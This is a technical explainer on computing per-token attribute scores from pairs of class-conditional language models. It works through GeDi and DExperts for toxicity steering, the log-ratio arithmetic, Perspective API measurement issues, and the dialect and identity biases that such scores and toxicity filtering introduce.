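# Per-token attribute scores from class-conditional language models, and their use as training weights

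## How two language models give each token a score

A per-token attribute score measures how strongly a word, or piece of a word, counts as evidence that a text has some attribute, such as toxicity or positive sentiment. One way to compute it is to compare two language models, one trained on text with the attribute and one trained on text without it. If the first model gives a word a higher probability than the second does, the word is evidence for the attribute. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) and *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used such comparisons for steering, which means changing a model's next-word probabilities while it writes, without changing its weights. The same scores might also be useful in training, to set how much each word of the training text counts, but whether they suit that use depends on exactly what they measure.

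### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives the probability of each possible next token given the preceding text. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Adding the same constant to every logit at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between those logits.

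The cross-entropy loss of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, in which every token normally counts equally. A token weight is a number that multiplies one token's loss before averaging.

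A class-conditional language model predicts the next token from the preceding text and a label. In *CTRL*, an early example, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text. They put a label, or "control code", before each passage to mark its source, such as Wikipedia, Books, Reviews or Horror. The loss is the usual one, except that every probability also depends on the label. Given the opening words "A knife", the model continued with a handle "pulled through the open hole in the front" under the label Horror, and described the knife as "a tool and this one does the job well" under Reviews.

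For toxicity, the labels are "toxic" and "non-toxic". Krause and colleagues fine-tuned a single model with both labels, while Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two models, one on each class. The difference matters little for scoring, because both methods give two probabilities for the same token after the same text.

### From Bayes' rule to a score for each token

Keskar and colleagues also used their model in reverse, to infer a text's likely label. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given a text is proportional to the probability of the text given the label, times the prior, which is the probability of the label before seeing the text. They set the same prior for every label because the proportions of the training data favoured the large sources too heavily. The results were sensitive to small changes in the text. For "Global warming is a lie", the best-matching source was a Reddit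 forum for simple explanations, but adding a full stop moved a forum for unpopular opinions to the top.

With two classes the rule takes a convenient form. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(text | toxic) = P(token 1 | toxic) × P(token 2 | token 1, toxic) × …

The same holds for "non-toxic". Dividing Bayes' rule for one class by Bayes' rule for the other removes the overall probability of the text, which appears in both. What remains is the odds of "toxic" against "non-toxic". Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

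log [P(toxic | text) / P(non-toxic | text)] = log [P(toxic) / P(non-toxic)] + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

where, for the token at position t,

rₜ = log P(token t | preceding text, toxic) − log P(token t | preceding text, non-toxic).

This rₜ is the token log-ratio. A positive value favours "toxic", and zero means both models give the token the same probability, however common or rare it is. The log-ratio equals the token's loss under the non-toxic model minus its loss under the toxic one, so anyone who can compute both models' training losses can compute the score.

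The token scores add up exactly to the total evidence. Statisticians call this quantity the weight of evidence, a term they associate mainly with I. J. Good. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013) traces its additivity to Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878 and credits Alan Turing with discovering it independently. That simple version requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of each other within each class, and the words of a sentence are not. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives a version that applies here, in which each piece of evidence is conditional on all the earlier ones, so independence is unnecessary. Language models provide these conditional probabilities.

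The token log-ratios add up exactly to the log-odds that the two models imply, but the models may be wrong. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) notes that a log-ratio from fitted models represents the evidence properly only if it is calibrated. For toxicity, calibration would mean that, in a collection with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, those with a total of 3 are toxic about twenty times as often as not, since e³ is about 20. The algebra does not guarantee this, and it may fail after an insult, where the non-toxic model has to predict the next token from a kind of text that was rare in its fine-tuning data.

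The division also depends on reading order, because each token is scored only on what it adds to the words before it. Later words don't change its score.

### Three scores for one sentence

The example below uses the sentence "You are a complete idiot today". Each word is one token, and the two classes have equal priors, so the prior term is zero. The log-ratios are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them.

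| Token | Token log-ratio | Sum so far | Running probability of "toxic" | Length-normalised running probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| are | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| complete | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| idiot | 3.0 | 4.2 | 0.985 | 0.70 |
| today | −0.1 | 4.1 | 0.984 | 0.66 |

The token log-ratio scores a single token given the text before it. A value of 3.0 for "idiot" means that the word is about twenty times as probable under the toxic model as under the non-toxic one. Only the ratio matters, so probabilities of 2% and 0.1% give the same score as 0.002% and 0.0001%. "Complete" scores 0.6 because an insult often follows it, and its score would be the same if the next word were "gentleman".

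The running class probability describes the text up to and including the current token. It equals 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the sum of the log-ratios so far plus the prior log-odds. In the last row, "today" is harmless and its log-ratio is slightly negative, but its running probability is 0.984, almost entirely because of the earlier token "idiot". Someone who read the running probabilities as scores for individual words would rate "today" as more toxic than "complete".

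The running probability also depends on the prior. If only 8% of texts were toxic, it would be 0.85 after "idiot" instead of 0.985, but none of the token log-ratios would change.

The length-normalised running probability divides the sum of the log-ratios by the number of tokens so far before converting it to a probability, so it reflects the average evidence per token. Krause and colleagues steer with a version of this score because they found that it made generation more robust for texts of varying length. Their version also multiplies the average by a scale factor learned in training, which is set to 1 in the table. Averaging weakens the effect of late evidence. Suppose that "idiot", with a log-ratio of 3.0, came as the fiftieth token, after forty-nine tokens with a log-ratio of zero. The ordinary running probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.95, but the length-normalised one would rise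 only to 0.515.

### Where the labels and the toxicity measurements come from

The two models can only reflect the labels of their training text, and for toxicity most of those labels come from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Krause and colleagues used the data from its Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, where "toxic" covers profanity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate, and trained on equal shares of toxic and non-toxic comments. Liu and colleagues used a later Jigsaw collection of 1.8 million online comments, 8% of them toxic. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes this collection. Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", with toxicity defined as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Liu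 and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did, counted it as non-toxic if none did, and excluded the rest. This gave them about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments.

Raters applied these labels to whole comments rather than individual words, so a token's log-ratio measures how strongly the token is associated with toxic comments, for whatever reason. Borkan and colleagues report that 28% of comments mentioning homosexuality were labeled toxic, against 8% of all comments. By Bayes' rule, such a mention is about four and a half times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones. That is a log-ratio of about 1.5, half that of "idiot" in the invented example. This rough calculation is about comments rather than tokens, and with a good model, some of the difference would come from context. Still, a harmless word can get a high score because people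 often attack the group it names.

Researchers have mostly judged what models write with a second Jigsaw product, the Perspective API, an online service that gives a piece of text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the standard test around it in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half to obtain a prompt of about twelve tokens. A model continues each prompt 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. The average maximum toxicity is the mean of each prompt's highest score. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48.

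An average maximum reflects only the most toxic continuation in each set, so it rises with the number of continuations. Without a prompt, GPT-2 reached 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. A value of 0.51 therefore does not mean that half of what the model writes is toxic.

Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with their own judgments and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents, but 80% on 100 texts generated by GPT-2, where the correlation also fell from 0.83 to 0.65. They interpret the score as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw calibrates it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the score corresponds to no real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalises it against a data set that is half toxic. These descriptions can both be right, because the score could be a probability that assumes half of all comments are toxic,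 just as the running class probability assumed equal priors in the earlier example. On that reading, a score of 0.5 is no evidence either way, so a comment with that score would have an 8% probability of being toxic in a collection where 8% of comments are toxic.

Comparing scores over time is a more serious problem, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a later rescoring of the RealToxicityPrompts data that found 49% fewer toxic prompts. Toxicity figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless someone scored all the texts at the same time. This will be possible only until Jigsaw ends the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

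Liu and colleagues trained the two DExperts models on human ratings, and had human judges compare outputs in addition to grading them with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the problem for DExperts when they describe a circle in which Perspective supplied the training labels and then graded the results. But the human raters followed the same guidelines that Jigsaw publishes for Perspective, so the training labels and the automatic grades are based on the same definition of toxicity, and neither can be used to check the score of a single word.

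### One position or a whole corpus

The lack of a check on single words does limited harm during steering. The method has to rank the candidates for the next token, which all have the same preceding text, position and prior. The sum so far and the length are also the same for every candidate, so all three scores rank the candidates in the same order. A method can use whichever score is convenient, although the strength of the steering will differ.

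Steering ranks candidate tokens at one position, so its scores don't need to be comparable between positions. Training weights require scores that can be compared across a whole corpus, such as those of "idiot" and "today" in the same comment and of a token halfway through an encyclopedia article. The choice of score affects which tokens are removed. A rule that removes every token with a running probability above 0.9 would remove both "idiot" and "today", while a rule that removes tokens with log-ratios above 2 would remove only "idiot". This raises the question of whether a score that ranks candidates at one position can also determine which tokens in a corpus should count for less, and by how much.

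## How GeDi scores tokens with Bayes' rule

GeDi steers a large language model with a smaller class-conditional language model, called the guide. It uses the guide's running class probability to determine which words the large model should write next. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (about 345 million parameters) as the guide and used it to steer GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters).

### One steering step

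Suppose the large model has written "You are a complete". GeDi runs the guide on these four words twice in parallel, once under the label "toxic" and once under "non-toxic". Each pass gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so subtracting the logarithms gives a token log-ratio for every candidate at once. GeDi adds each candidate's log-ratio to the sum from the earlier tokens and converts the result to a class probability:

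P(non-toxic | text and candidate) = 1 / (1 + exp(α × S / t − b))

Here S is the sum of the log-ratios and t is the number of tokens, both counting the candidate token. α is a scale factor learned in training, and b is the prior log-odds in favour of "non-toxic". With α = 1 and b = 0, "idiot" gets 0.30, which is one minus its length-normalised value in the earlier table.

GeDi then multiplies the large model's probability for each candidate by this class probability raised to a power ω, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

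P(candidate | text, steered) ∝ P(candidate | text, large model) × P(non-toxic | text and candidate)^ω

With ω = 1 and no length normalisation, this would be Bayes' rule, with the large model supplying the prior probability of each word. Krause and colleagues set ω to 30, which makes the steering much stronger. If "gentleman" has a log-ratio of −2.2, its class probability is 0.55. The steering would then favour "gentleman" over "idiot" by a factor of 1.8 with ω = 1, and by a factor of tens of millions with ω = 30. At ω = 30, "idiot" has almost no chance of being chosen, even if the large model gives it a much higher probability.

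The length normalisation makes the effect much weaker later in a text. If the same two words were candidates for the fiftieth token, after forty-nine neutral ones, the factor would be only about 5.

The weighting leaves every candidate with some probability, so GeDi also removes some candidates. It ranks them by class probability and keeps them from the top down until they hold at least 20% of the weighted probability. It also keeps any candidate whose class probability is above a threshold τ, normally 0.8. The first rule leaves the large model with some plausible candidates. The second stops the filter from removing harmless words at positions where nearly every candidate is harmless.

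This scoring takes little compute because the evidence adds up token by token. GeDi needs only two passes of the guide to score the whole vocabulary. An ordinary classifier, which takes a text and returns a class probability, would have to score a separate continuation for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. *FUDGE* (2021), another steering method, uses a classifier this way, computing a prediction for each candidate it considers.

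PPLM (plug and play language models), the main steering method at the time, changes the large model's hidden states instead of scoring candidates. These states are the internal numbers from which the model computes its predictions. PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on them, and at each token it adjusts them several times in the direction given by the classifier's gradient. With GPT-2 XL, PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token and GeDi took 0.095, so GeDi was about 33 times as fast.

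### Training the guide

Krause and colleagues train the guide on a mixture of two losses:

loss = λ × generative loss + (1 − λ) × discriminative loss

The generative loss is the usual average cross-entropy of the tokens in a text, given the text's true label. The discriminative loss is the negative log probability that the guide assigns to the true label given the whole text, computed with the class probability formula above. With λ = 1, the guide is an ordinary class-conditional language model.

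The second loss, the discriminative one, is needed because the first doesn't directly reward telling the classes apart. Most words in a comment are about equally likely under both labels, so a model can predict text well while making little use of the label. The discriminative loss corrects this, but it depends on a text only through the sum of its log-ratios, which is a weakness for anyone who wants scores for individual tokens.

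In the invented sentence "You are a complete idiot today", the log-ratios add up to 4.1, of which "idiot" contributes 3.0. If all six tokens had a log-ratio of 0.68 instead, the sum and the discriminative loss would be the same. The loss has the same derivative with respect to every log-ratio, so when the sentence is labeled toxic, training pushes up the score of "You" as hard as the score of "idiot".

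Other texts limit this a little. "You are a complete gentleman" begins with the same four tokens but should get a low total, so the guide can separate the two sentences only by what comes after "complete". But the discriminative loss doesn't determine whether the guide should put the evidence on "idiot" or on the words after it.

Only the generative loss ties each score to its own token, because it gives the guide a target at every position. Under each label, toxic or non-toxic, the guide has to match how often each token follows the preceding text in comments with that label. If it did this perfectly for both labels, each log-ratio would equal the true one. So a lower λ may give a better classifier of whole texts, but it also weakens the generative loss.

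Krause and colleagues found that putting more weight on the discriminative loss improved classification accuracy but worsened perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. This is probably because the guide can lower the discriminative loss by giving a text's actual words less probability under the wrong label, regardless of which words gain that probability. In topic steering, the generated text matched the requested topic 74% of the time with the mixed loss, against 61% with the generative loss alone. These are all measurements of whole texts, so we can't tell from them whether the mixed loss moved evidence from one token to another.

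### Generative and discriminative classifiers

The guide is a generative classifier, because it models the text given each label and then applies Bayes' rule. A discriminative classifier directly models the label given the text. Researchers have compared the two since the 1970s and have usually found that generative classifiers do better with few labeled examples and discriminative ones do better with many.

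*Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) found the same advantage for generative classifiers on small datasets, using recurrent networks, which preceded transformers. The generative classifiers were slower to train because they had to compute probabilities over the whole vocabulary. With 115,000 examples, a good generative model took about two hours and a discriminative one about 20 minutes. So although GeDi takes less compute than other ways of steering, a generative model takes more compute than a discriminative one for classifying finished text.

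Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers on nine datasets, including one of hate speech. The earlier finding held only in part. Twelve-layer generative models beat the discriminative classifier when data was scarce, but their advantage shrank as the data grew. One-layer generative models never had an advantage. With all the data, generative models that predict the next token, as GeDi's guide does, were less accurate than the discriminative classifier and more sensitive to noise. In the twelve-layer models, deleting 38% of the tokens at random reduced the generative model's score by a tenth, while the same drop in the discriminative model's score required deleting 51%.

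These results support adding a discriminative loss when labeled data is plentiful. But Kasa and colleagues trained every model from scratch, whereas GeDi's guide starts from a pretrained GPT-2, so a discriminative classifier may need more or less data to overtake it. They also found that larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and sometimes worse, so a bigger guide may not give more reliable log-ratios.

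### Results, and texts that ended too early

GeDi reduced toxicity in the models of its time. Human raters scored text from 1 to 3, with higher scores meaning more toxic, and gave GPT-2 XL's text an average of 1.45. GeDi lowered this to 1.17 with λ = 0.6 and to 1.13 with the generative loss alone, which cut the excess over the minimum score of 1 by 62% and 71% respectively. Adding the discriminative loss therefore didn't reduce toxicity further, though it had helped with topics. However, text from the guide with λ = 0.6 got the highest ratings for linguistic quality.

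Krause and colleagues also tested whether a guide works on a different kind of text from its training data. They trained a guide on positive and negative movie reviews, then used it to steer GPT-2 XL as it continued passages from books. A class-conditional model trained on reviews tends to make its output read like a review. With GeDi, the sentiment changed but the text still resembled a book.

The subtraction in the log-ratio explains why. Both passes of the guide give words like "film" and "actor" similarly high probabilities, so these words score near zero, and mostly the difference in sentiment remains. This suggests that such scores may be useful outside the data that produced them, though positive and negative reviews differ more cleanly than toxic and non-toxic comments, which may also differ in topic and dialect.

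In detoxification, the guide pushed the large model to end its texts early, a fault Krause and colleagues describe in an appendix. The guide couldn't confidently classify a text as non-toxic until the text was finished. No single word can make a comment non-toxic the way an insult can make it toxic, and a harmless opening is weak evidence because many toxic comments also begin harmlessly.

The end-of-text token, on the other hand, is good evidence. After a harmless sentence, the guide might give it a probability of 5% under the non-toxic label but only 1% under the toxic label, because a toxic text would probably still have an insult to come. The token's log-ratio would then be −1.6, which is stronger evidence for "non-toxic" than most ordinary words provide, and the exponent of 30 would amplify it.

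This score is valid evidence about the comment, because a comment that ends without an insult is more likely to be non-toxic. But it doesn't imply that the end-of-text token is itself non-toxic, or that a model should produce more of it.

To stop the early endings, Krause and colleagues manually added a bias b of 2 in favour of "non-toxic" and raised the threshold τ to 0.97. With this bias, a text with no evidence either way has a 0.88 probability of being non-toxic instead of 0.5. Because the probability is already close to 1, the same log-ratio has a smaller effect, and for a nearly neutral text the push towards ending falls to about a quarter of its former strength. The higher threshold was necessary because 0.88 is already above the usual 0.8, so the filter would have let almost every candidate through.

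The bias is a compromise because it weakens the steering for every word, not only for the end-of-text token. *FUDGE* instead trains its classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have the wanted attribute. This should make the probabilities early in a text more accurate than GeDi's, since GeDi's discriminative loss uses only complete texts. It wouldn't entirely remove the reward for stopping, because a text that has ended harmlessly is still more likely to be classified as harmless than one that could go on to include an insult.

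### Dialects and the names of groups

Dialect can raise a harmless word's toxicity score, just as the name of an often-attacked group can. Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested this with GeDi and three other detoxification methods in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). They measured how well the steered models predicted non-toxic tweets in African-American English and each tweet's equivalent in what they call White-Aligned English.

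Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets as on the White-Aligned English ones. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's ω, the ratio rose to almost 400, and the gap in average loss per token grew from 1.1 to 6.0 nats.

This is a fairly direct test of the guide's scores, though Xu and colleagues didn't present it as one. The large model stayed the same, and ω only controls how much the guide's class probabilities count. So the gap could grow as it did only if the guide gave the words of the African-American English tweets lower "non-toxic" probabilities, relative to the alternatives, than it gave the words of their equivalents.

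The ratio of 400 probably exaggerates the practical harm, because perplexity becomes enormous when a model gives almost no probability to even a few words in the text. At GeDi's usual ω of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 to compare GeDi with the other methods. The guide was also trained on online comments rather than tweets, which would make it less reliable on both dialects.

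Human judgments support the same conclusion, however. Xu and colleagues had the models continue 50 prompts in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with unsteered GPT-2's. GeDi's text was less toxic, but more than 80% of the crowdworkers found it less relevant to the prompt. They preferred GeDi on relevance only half as often for African-American English prompts as for White-Aligned English ones.

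The poor ratings seem to conflict with the good linguistic quality that Krause and colleagues reported. Xu and colleagues used smaller models, with GPT-2 small guiding the text generated by GPT-2 medium, and a different sampling method. These differences might explain the lower quality overall, but not the difference between the dialects.

Xu and colleagues trace that difference to the toxicity labels. Raters who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and the names of minority groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. PPLM doesn't use class-conditional language models but had a similar problem, so Bayes' rule isn't the cause. PPLM increased perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic White-Aligned English tweets, but by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

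Later work suggests that generative classifiers may be less affected by such associations than discriminative ones. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained both kinds from scratch on the Jigsaw comments and grouped the comments by label and by which identities they mention. The generative classifier was right 61.4% of the time on its worst group, compared with 53.3% for a standard discriminative classifier on its own worst group.

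Li and colleagues argue that a discriminative classifier can stop learning once a few shortcuts, such as identity terms, predict most of the labels, while a generative one has to model every word. If they are right, the generative part of GeDi's loss helps reduce bias as well as place the evidence on the right token.

The generative classifier had a lower overall accuracy, at 79.8% against 90.6%. Overall accuracy is a weak measure of how well either classifier recognises toxicity, because calling every comment non-toxic would score 92% if about 8% of the test comments were toxic, as in the full collection. Worst-group accuracy is more informative, and 61.4% is still poor. A generative guide would probably inherit much of the bias that Xu and colleagues found.

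### When the bias enters through training

A model trained on filtered text keeps the effects of the filtering, whereas steering can be turned off. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web pages, then trained others on the same collection without the documents whose Perspective scores exceeded a threshold. In effect, they gave every token in a removed document a weight of zero. They didn't test GeDi, and their scores came from Perspective rather than from language models, but the experiment shows how selecting training data by toxicity score can affect a model.

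The filtering reduced toxicity according to the usual automatic measure. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents, and the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.17. The model also became worse at predicting text, with a loss similar to that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size. The loss increased by 34% on the most toxic documents, but by only 7% on the least toxic ones.

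Filtering also affected groups unevenly. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but after filtering, the loss was clearly higher for sentences about the women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it, so the filter created a new disadvantage. The model was already worse on African-American English, and filtering increased the gap, which agrees with what Xu and colleagues found for steering.

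Human raters found almost no toxicity in the strictly filtered model's continuations of tweets in either African-American English or White-Aligned English. The average scores were 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the error for 100 samples each. By Perspective's scores, the model was still more likely to produce toxic continuations for African-American English, with a probability of 0.22 against 0.14.

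After strong filtering, most of the texts that Perspective rated as likely toxic were false alarms, and 30% of those scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Filtering more strictly to lower the automatic score further might therefore remove more harmless text about gay people without making the model less toxic.

A model can also be biased without much effect on its loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter that accepts at least a fraction ε of a model's finished outputs can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε) / n, where n is the document's length in tokens. A filter that rejected 99% of a model's 100-token texts could therefore add at most 0.05 to the loss per token, even if it rejected every text about women. A small difference in loss between groups is thus only weak evidence of fairness, though a large one is good evidence of bias.

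The problem has persisted beyond these models and filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared strategies for removing harmful text from pretraining data and found that every strategy based on word lists or classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Filters for text quality seemed at first to affect men more, but they didn't reliably remove harmful text.

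## How DExperts scores tokens with two fine-tuned models

DExperts steers with the token log-ratio itself, whereas GeDi first converts it to a class probability. Liu and colleagues fine-tune one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on non-toxic comments and another, the anti-expert, on toxic comments. A third model, the base model, generates the text, and at each position the two fine-tuned models raise or lower the probabilities of its candidate tokens.

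### The formula

All three models read the same preceding text, and DExperts combines their logits as follows:

steered logit = base logit + α × (expert logit − anti-expert logit)

The softmax function then turns the steered logits into probabilities. The number α sets the strength of the steering, and α = 0 gives the base model unchanged. The same rule can be written with probabilities:

P(token | text, steered) ∝ P(token | text, base) × [P(token | text, expert) / P(token | text, anti-expert)]^α

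The two forms agree because, at a given position, each token's logit differs from its log-probability by the same constant.

The logarithm of the fraction is the token log-ratio with its sign reversed, because the non-toxic model's probability is the numerator. With α = 2, and before rescaling, a log-ratio of 3.0 for "idiot" multiplies the word's probability by e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025, and a log-ratio of −2.2 for "gentleman" multiplies its probability by about 81. The steering therefore multiplies the probability of "gentleman" relative to "idiot" by about 33,000.

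This factor is the same for the fifth token as for the fiftieth, whereas GeDi's factor for these two words fell from tens of millions to about 5. DExperts has no prior, running sum or length normalisation, so an earlier insult affects a later word's score only by changing what the two models predict there. This makes the score easier to use for other purposes, and later methods have used such a pair of models to mask words in finished text and to weight tokens in preference training.

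### Restricting the candidates first

GeDi's class probability can't exceed 1, so further evidence adds little to the score of a word that is already clearly non-toxic. The ratio in DExperts has no upper limit and can be very large for a token to which both models assign almost no probability.

Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of one in 100,000, and the token's log-ratio is −6. With α = 2, the steering multiplies that probability by about 160,000. Before rescaling, the token then has a weight of 1.6, while the base model's original probabilities sum to only 1. The ratio might also be mostly noise, since the token probably never appeared in a similar context in either fine-tuned model's training data.

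Liu and colleagues avoid this by restricting the candidates before they apply the ratio. They use nucleus sampling, which keeps the base model's most probable tokens until these hold 90% of its probability, and set every other logit to minus infinity. The base model determines which words fit the text, and the two fine-tuned models only adjust the probabilities of those words. Wrong ratios for implausible tokens therefore don't affect the output. But if every plausible candidate is toxic, steering can't avoid a toxic token.

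DExperts needs only the base model's output, so Liu and colleagues could also apply it to Ada, a small version of GPT-3 that they could access only through OpenAI's API. The API returned the 100 most probable tokens at each position, which was enough for DExperts to reduce the average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

### Why both models learn from comments

Besides toxicity, a model fine-tuned on online comments learns to address other people, argue about the news and make spelling mistakes. The expert and the anti-expert both learn these habits, so the habits largely cancel in the ratio, as words like "film" did with GeDi. Liu and colleagues include the expert because it models the same kind of text as the anti-expert, which makes the contrast more effective. They don't expect it to be free of social bias, which they consider impossible for a language model. As with GeDi, differences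 in topic or dialect between toxic and non-toxic comments remain in the score.

When Liu and colleagues generated text directly from the expert, the average maximum toxicity was 0.485, only a little below GPT-2's 0.527. Combining the expert with the anti-expert and the base model reduced the figure to 0.314, so most of the improvement came from the difference between the two fine-tuned models.

The pattern was similar for sentiment, with experts fine-tuned on about 5,000 positive and 4,700 negative movie reviews. After neutral prompts, 80% of the positive expert's continuations were positive, but it tended to turn every text towards movies, and its perplexity was 64. With DExperts, 94% of continuations were positive and the perplexity was 46.

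### The 2021 experiment

Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, as the base model. They fine-tuned experts of three sizes on the 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic Jigsaw comments. They then sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They set α to 2.0 after looking at how it affected toxicity and fluency.

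| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
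| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

The perplexity of the generated text is computed with the larger GPT-2 XL, and a lower value suggests more fluent text. The last column measures variety as the number of different three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

DExperts was less toxic than GeDi and had a much lower perplexity. Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' probabilities directly works better than using them to estimate a class probability. The comparison supports this, but the two methods also used different Jigsaw data, and GeDi's guide had an additional discriminative loss. The settings listed for GeDi include a repetition penalty of 1.2, which may have increased its perplexity, and a threshold of 0.8 instead of the 0.97 that Krause and colleagues chose for detoxification.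 For sentiment, Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi on the same reviews as their experts, and it performed slightly worse, so different data doesn't explain the gap there.

The small experts reduced toxicity slightly more than the large ones, though their text was less fluent. Steering therefore doesn't require two large models. Generating each continuation took 0.186 seconds with small experts and 0.334 with large ones, compared with 0.094 for GPT-2 alone and 0.276 for GeDi.

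In a human evaluation, crowdworkers compared 960 pairs of continuations, with three workers judging each pair. They rated DExperts less toxic more often than each of GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and the model trained further on non-toxic web text. Against GPT-2, they judged DExperts less toxic 10% more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent. The fall in toxicity probability, from 0.520 to 0.128, is larger, but that measure counts a prompt if even one of 25 continuations is toxic. The crowdworkers saw only one continuation from each model, and in most pairs both were probably harmless.

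Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the experts on much less text. With 40,960 tokens for each expert, or about 650 comments, toxicity fell to about GeDi's level after three minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor. More data improved the result. A few hundred comments may be enough because they contain the most common insults, and making those words less likely prevents much of the toxicity that Perspective detects. The result with 650 comments gives little reason to trust the log-ratios of ordinary words, which a model can hardly learn from so few examples.

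### What the score loses without a non-toxic model

In the anti-expert-only version, the base model also takes the place of the expert:

steered logit = (1 + α) × base logit − α × anti-expert logit

This version needs no non-toxic comments, and it still reduced toxicity slightly more than GeDi. But its perplexity was 52.02, compared with 32.41 for the full method, and its text was more repetitive.

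The loss follows from what the new score contains. For any token,

log [P(base) / P(anti-expert)] = log [P(expert) / P(anti-expert)] + log [P(base) / P(expert)]

The first term on the right is the score that the full method uses. The second compares the base model's usual web text with non-toxic comments, so it mostly reflects how web pages differ from comments. Suppose "you" is three times as probable in comments as on web pages, whether or not the comments are toxic. The full method would leave the word's probability unchanged before rescaling, but with α = 2 the anti-expert-only version would divide it by nine. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute that version's lower fluency and variety to a less effective contrast between the two models.

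Removing the expert mattered even more for sentiment. After prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the full method produced positive text 36% of the time, compared with 4% for the version with only a negative anti-expert. That version used a lower α (2.0 instead of 3.2), which may explain part of the gap. But making negative words less likely also raises the probability of neutral words, so it doesn't by itself make positive words likely.

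The second term should be smaller if the anti-expert learns from the same kind of text as the base model. Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the most toxic documents in an open copy of GPT-2's training text. On 1,225 prompts chosen because they had made every tested model write toxic text, steering away from this toxic model reduced the share of toxic continuations from 38.9% to 29.5%. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the least toxic documents instead reduced the share to 11.2%, and doing both reduced it to 5.75%.

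Park and Rudzicz didn't measure fluency, so their results can't show whether matching the text sources prevents the damage. They also used a different formula, which lowers a token's probability according to the absolute difference between the two models' probabilities. This penalises common toxic words heavily and has almost no effect on rare ones. For example, a token with a probability of 2% under the toxic model and 0.1% under the base model would keep only about 15% of its probability, while one with 0.002% and 0.0001%, which has the same log-ratio, would keep 99.8%.

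### Replication and other languages

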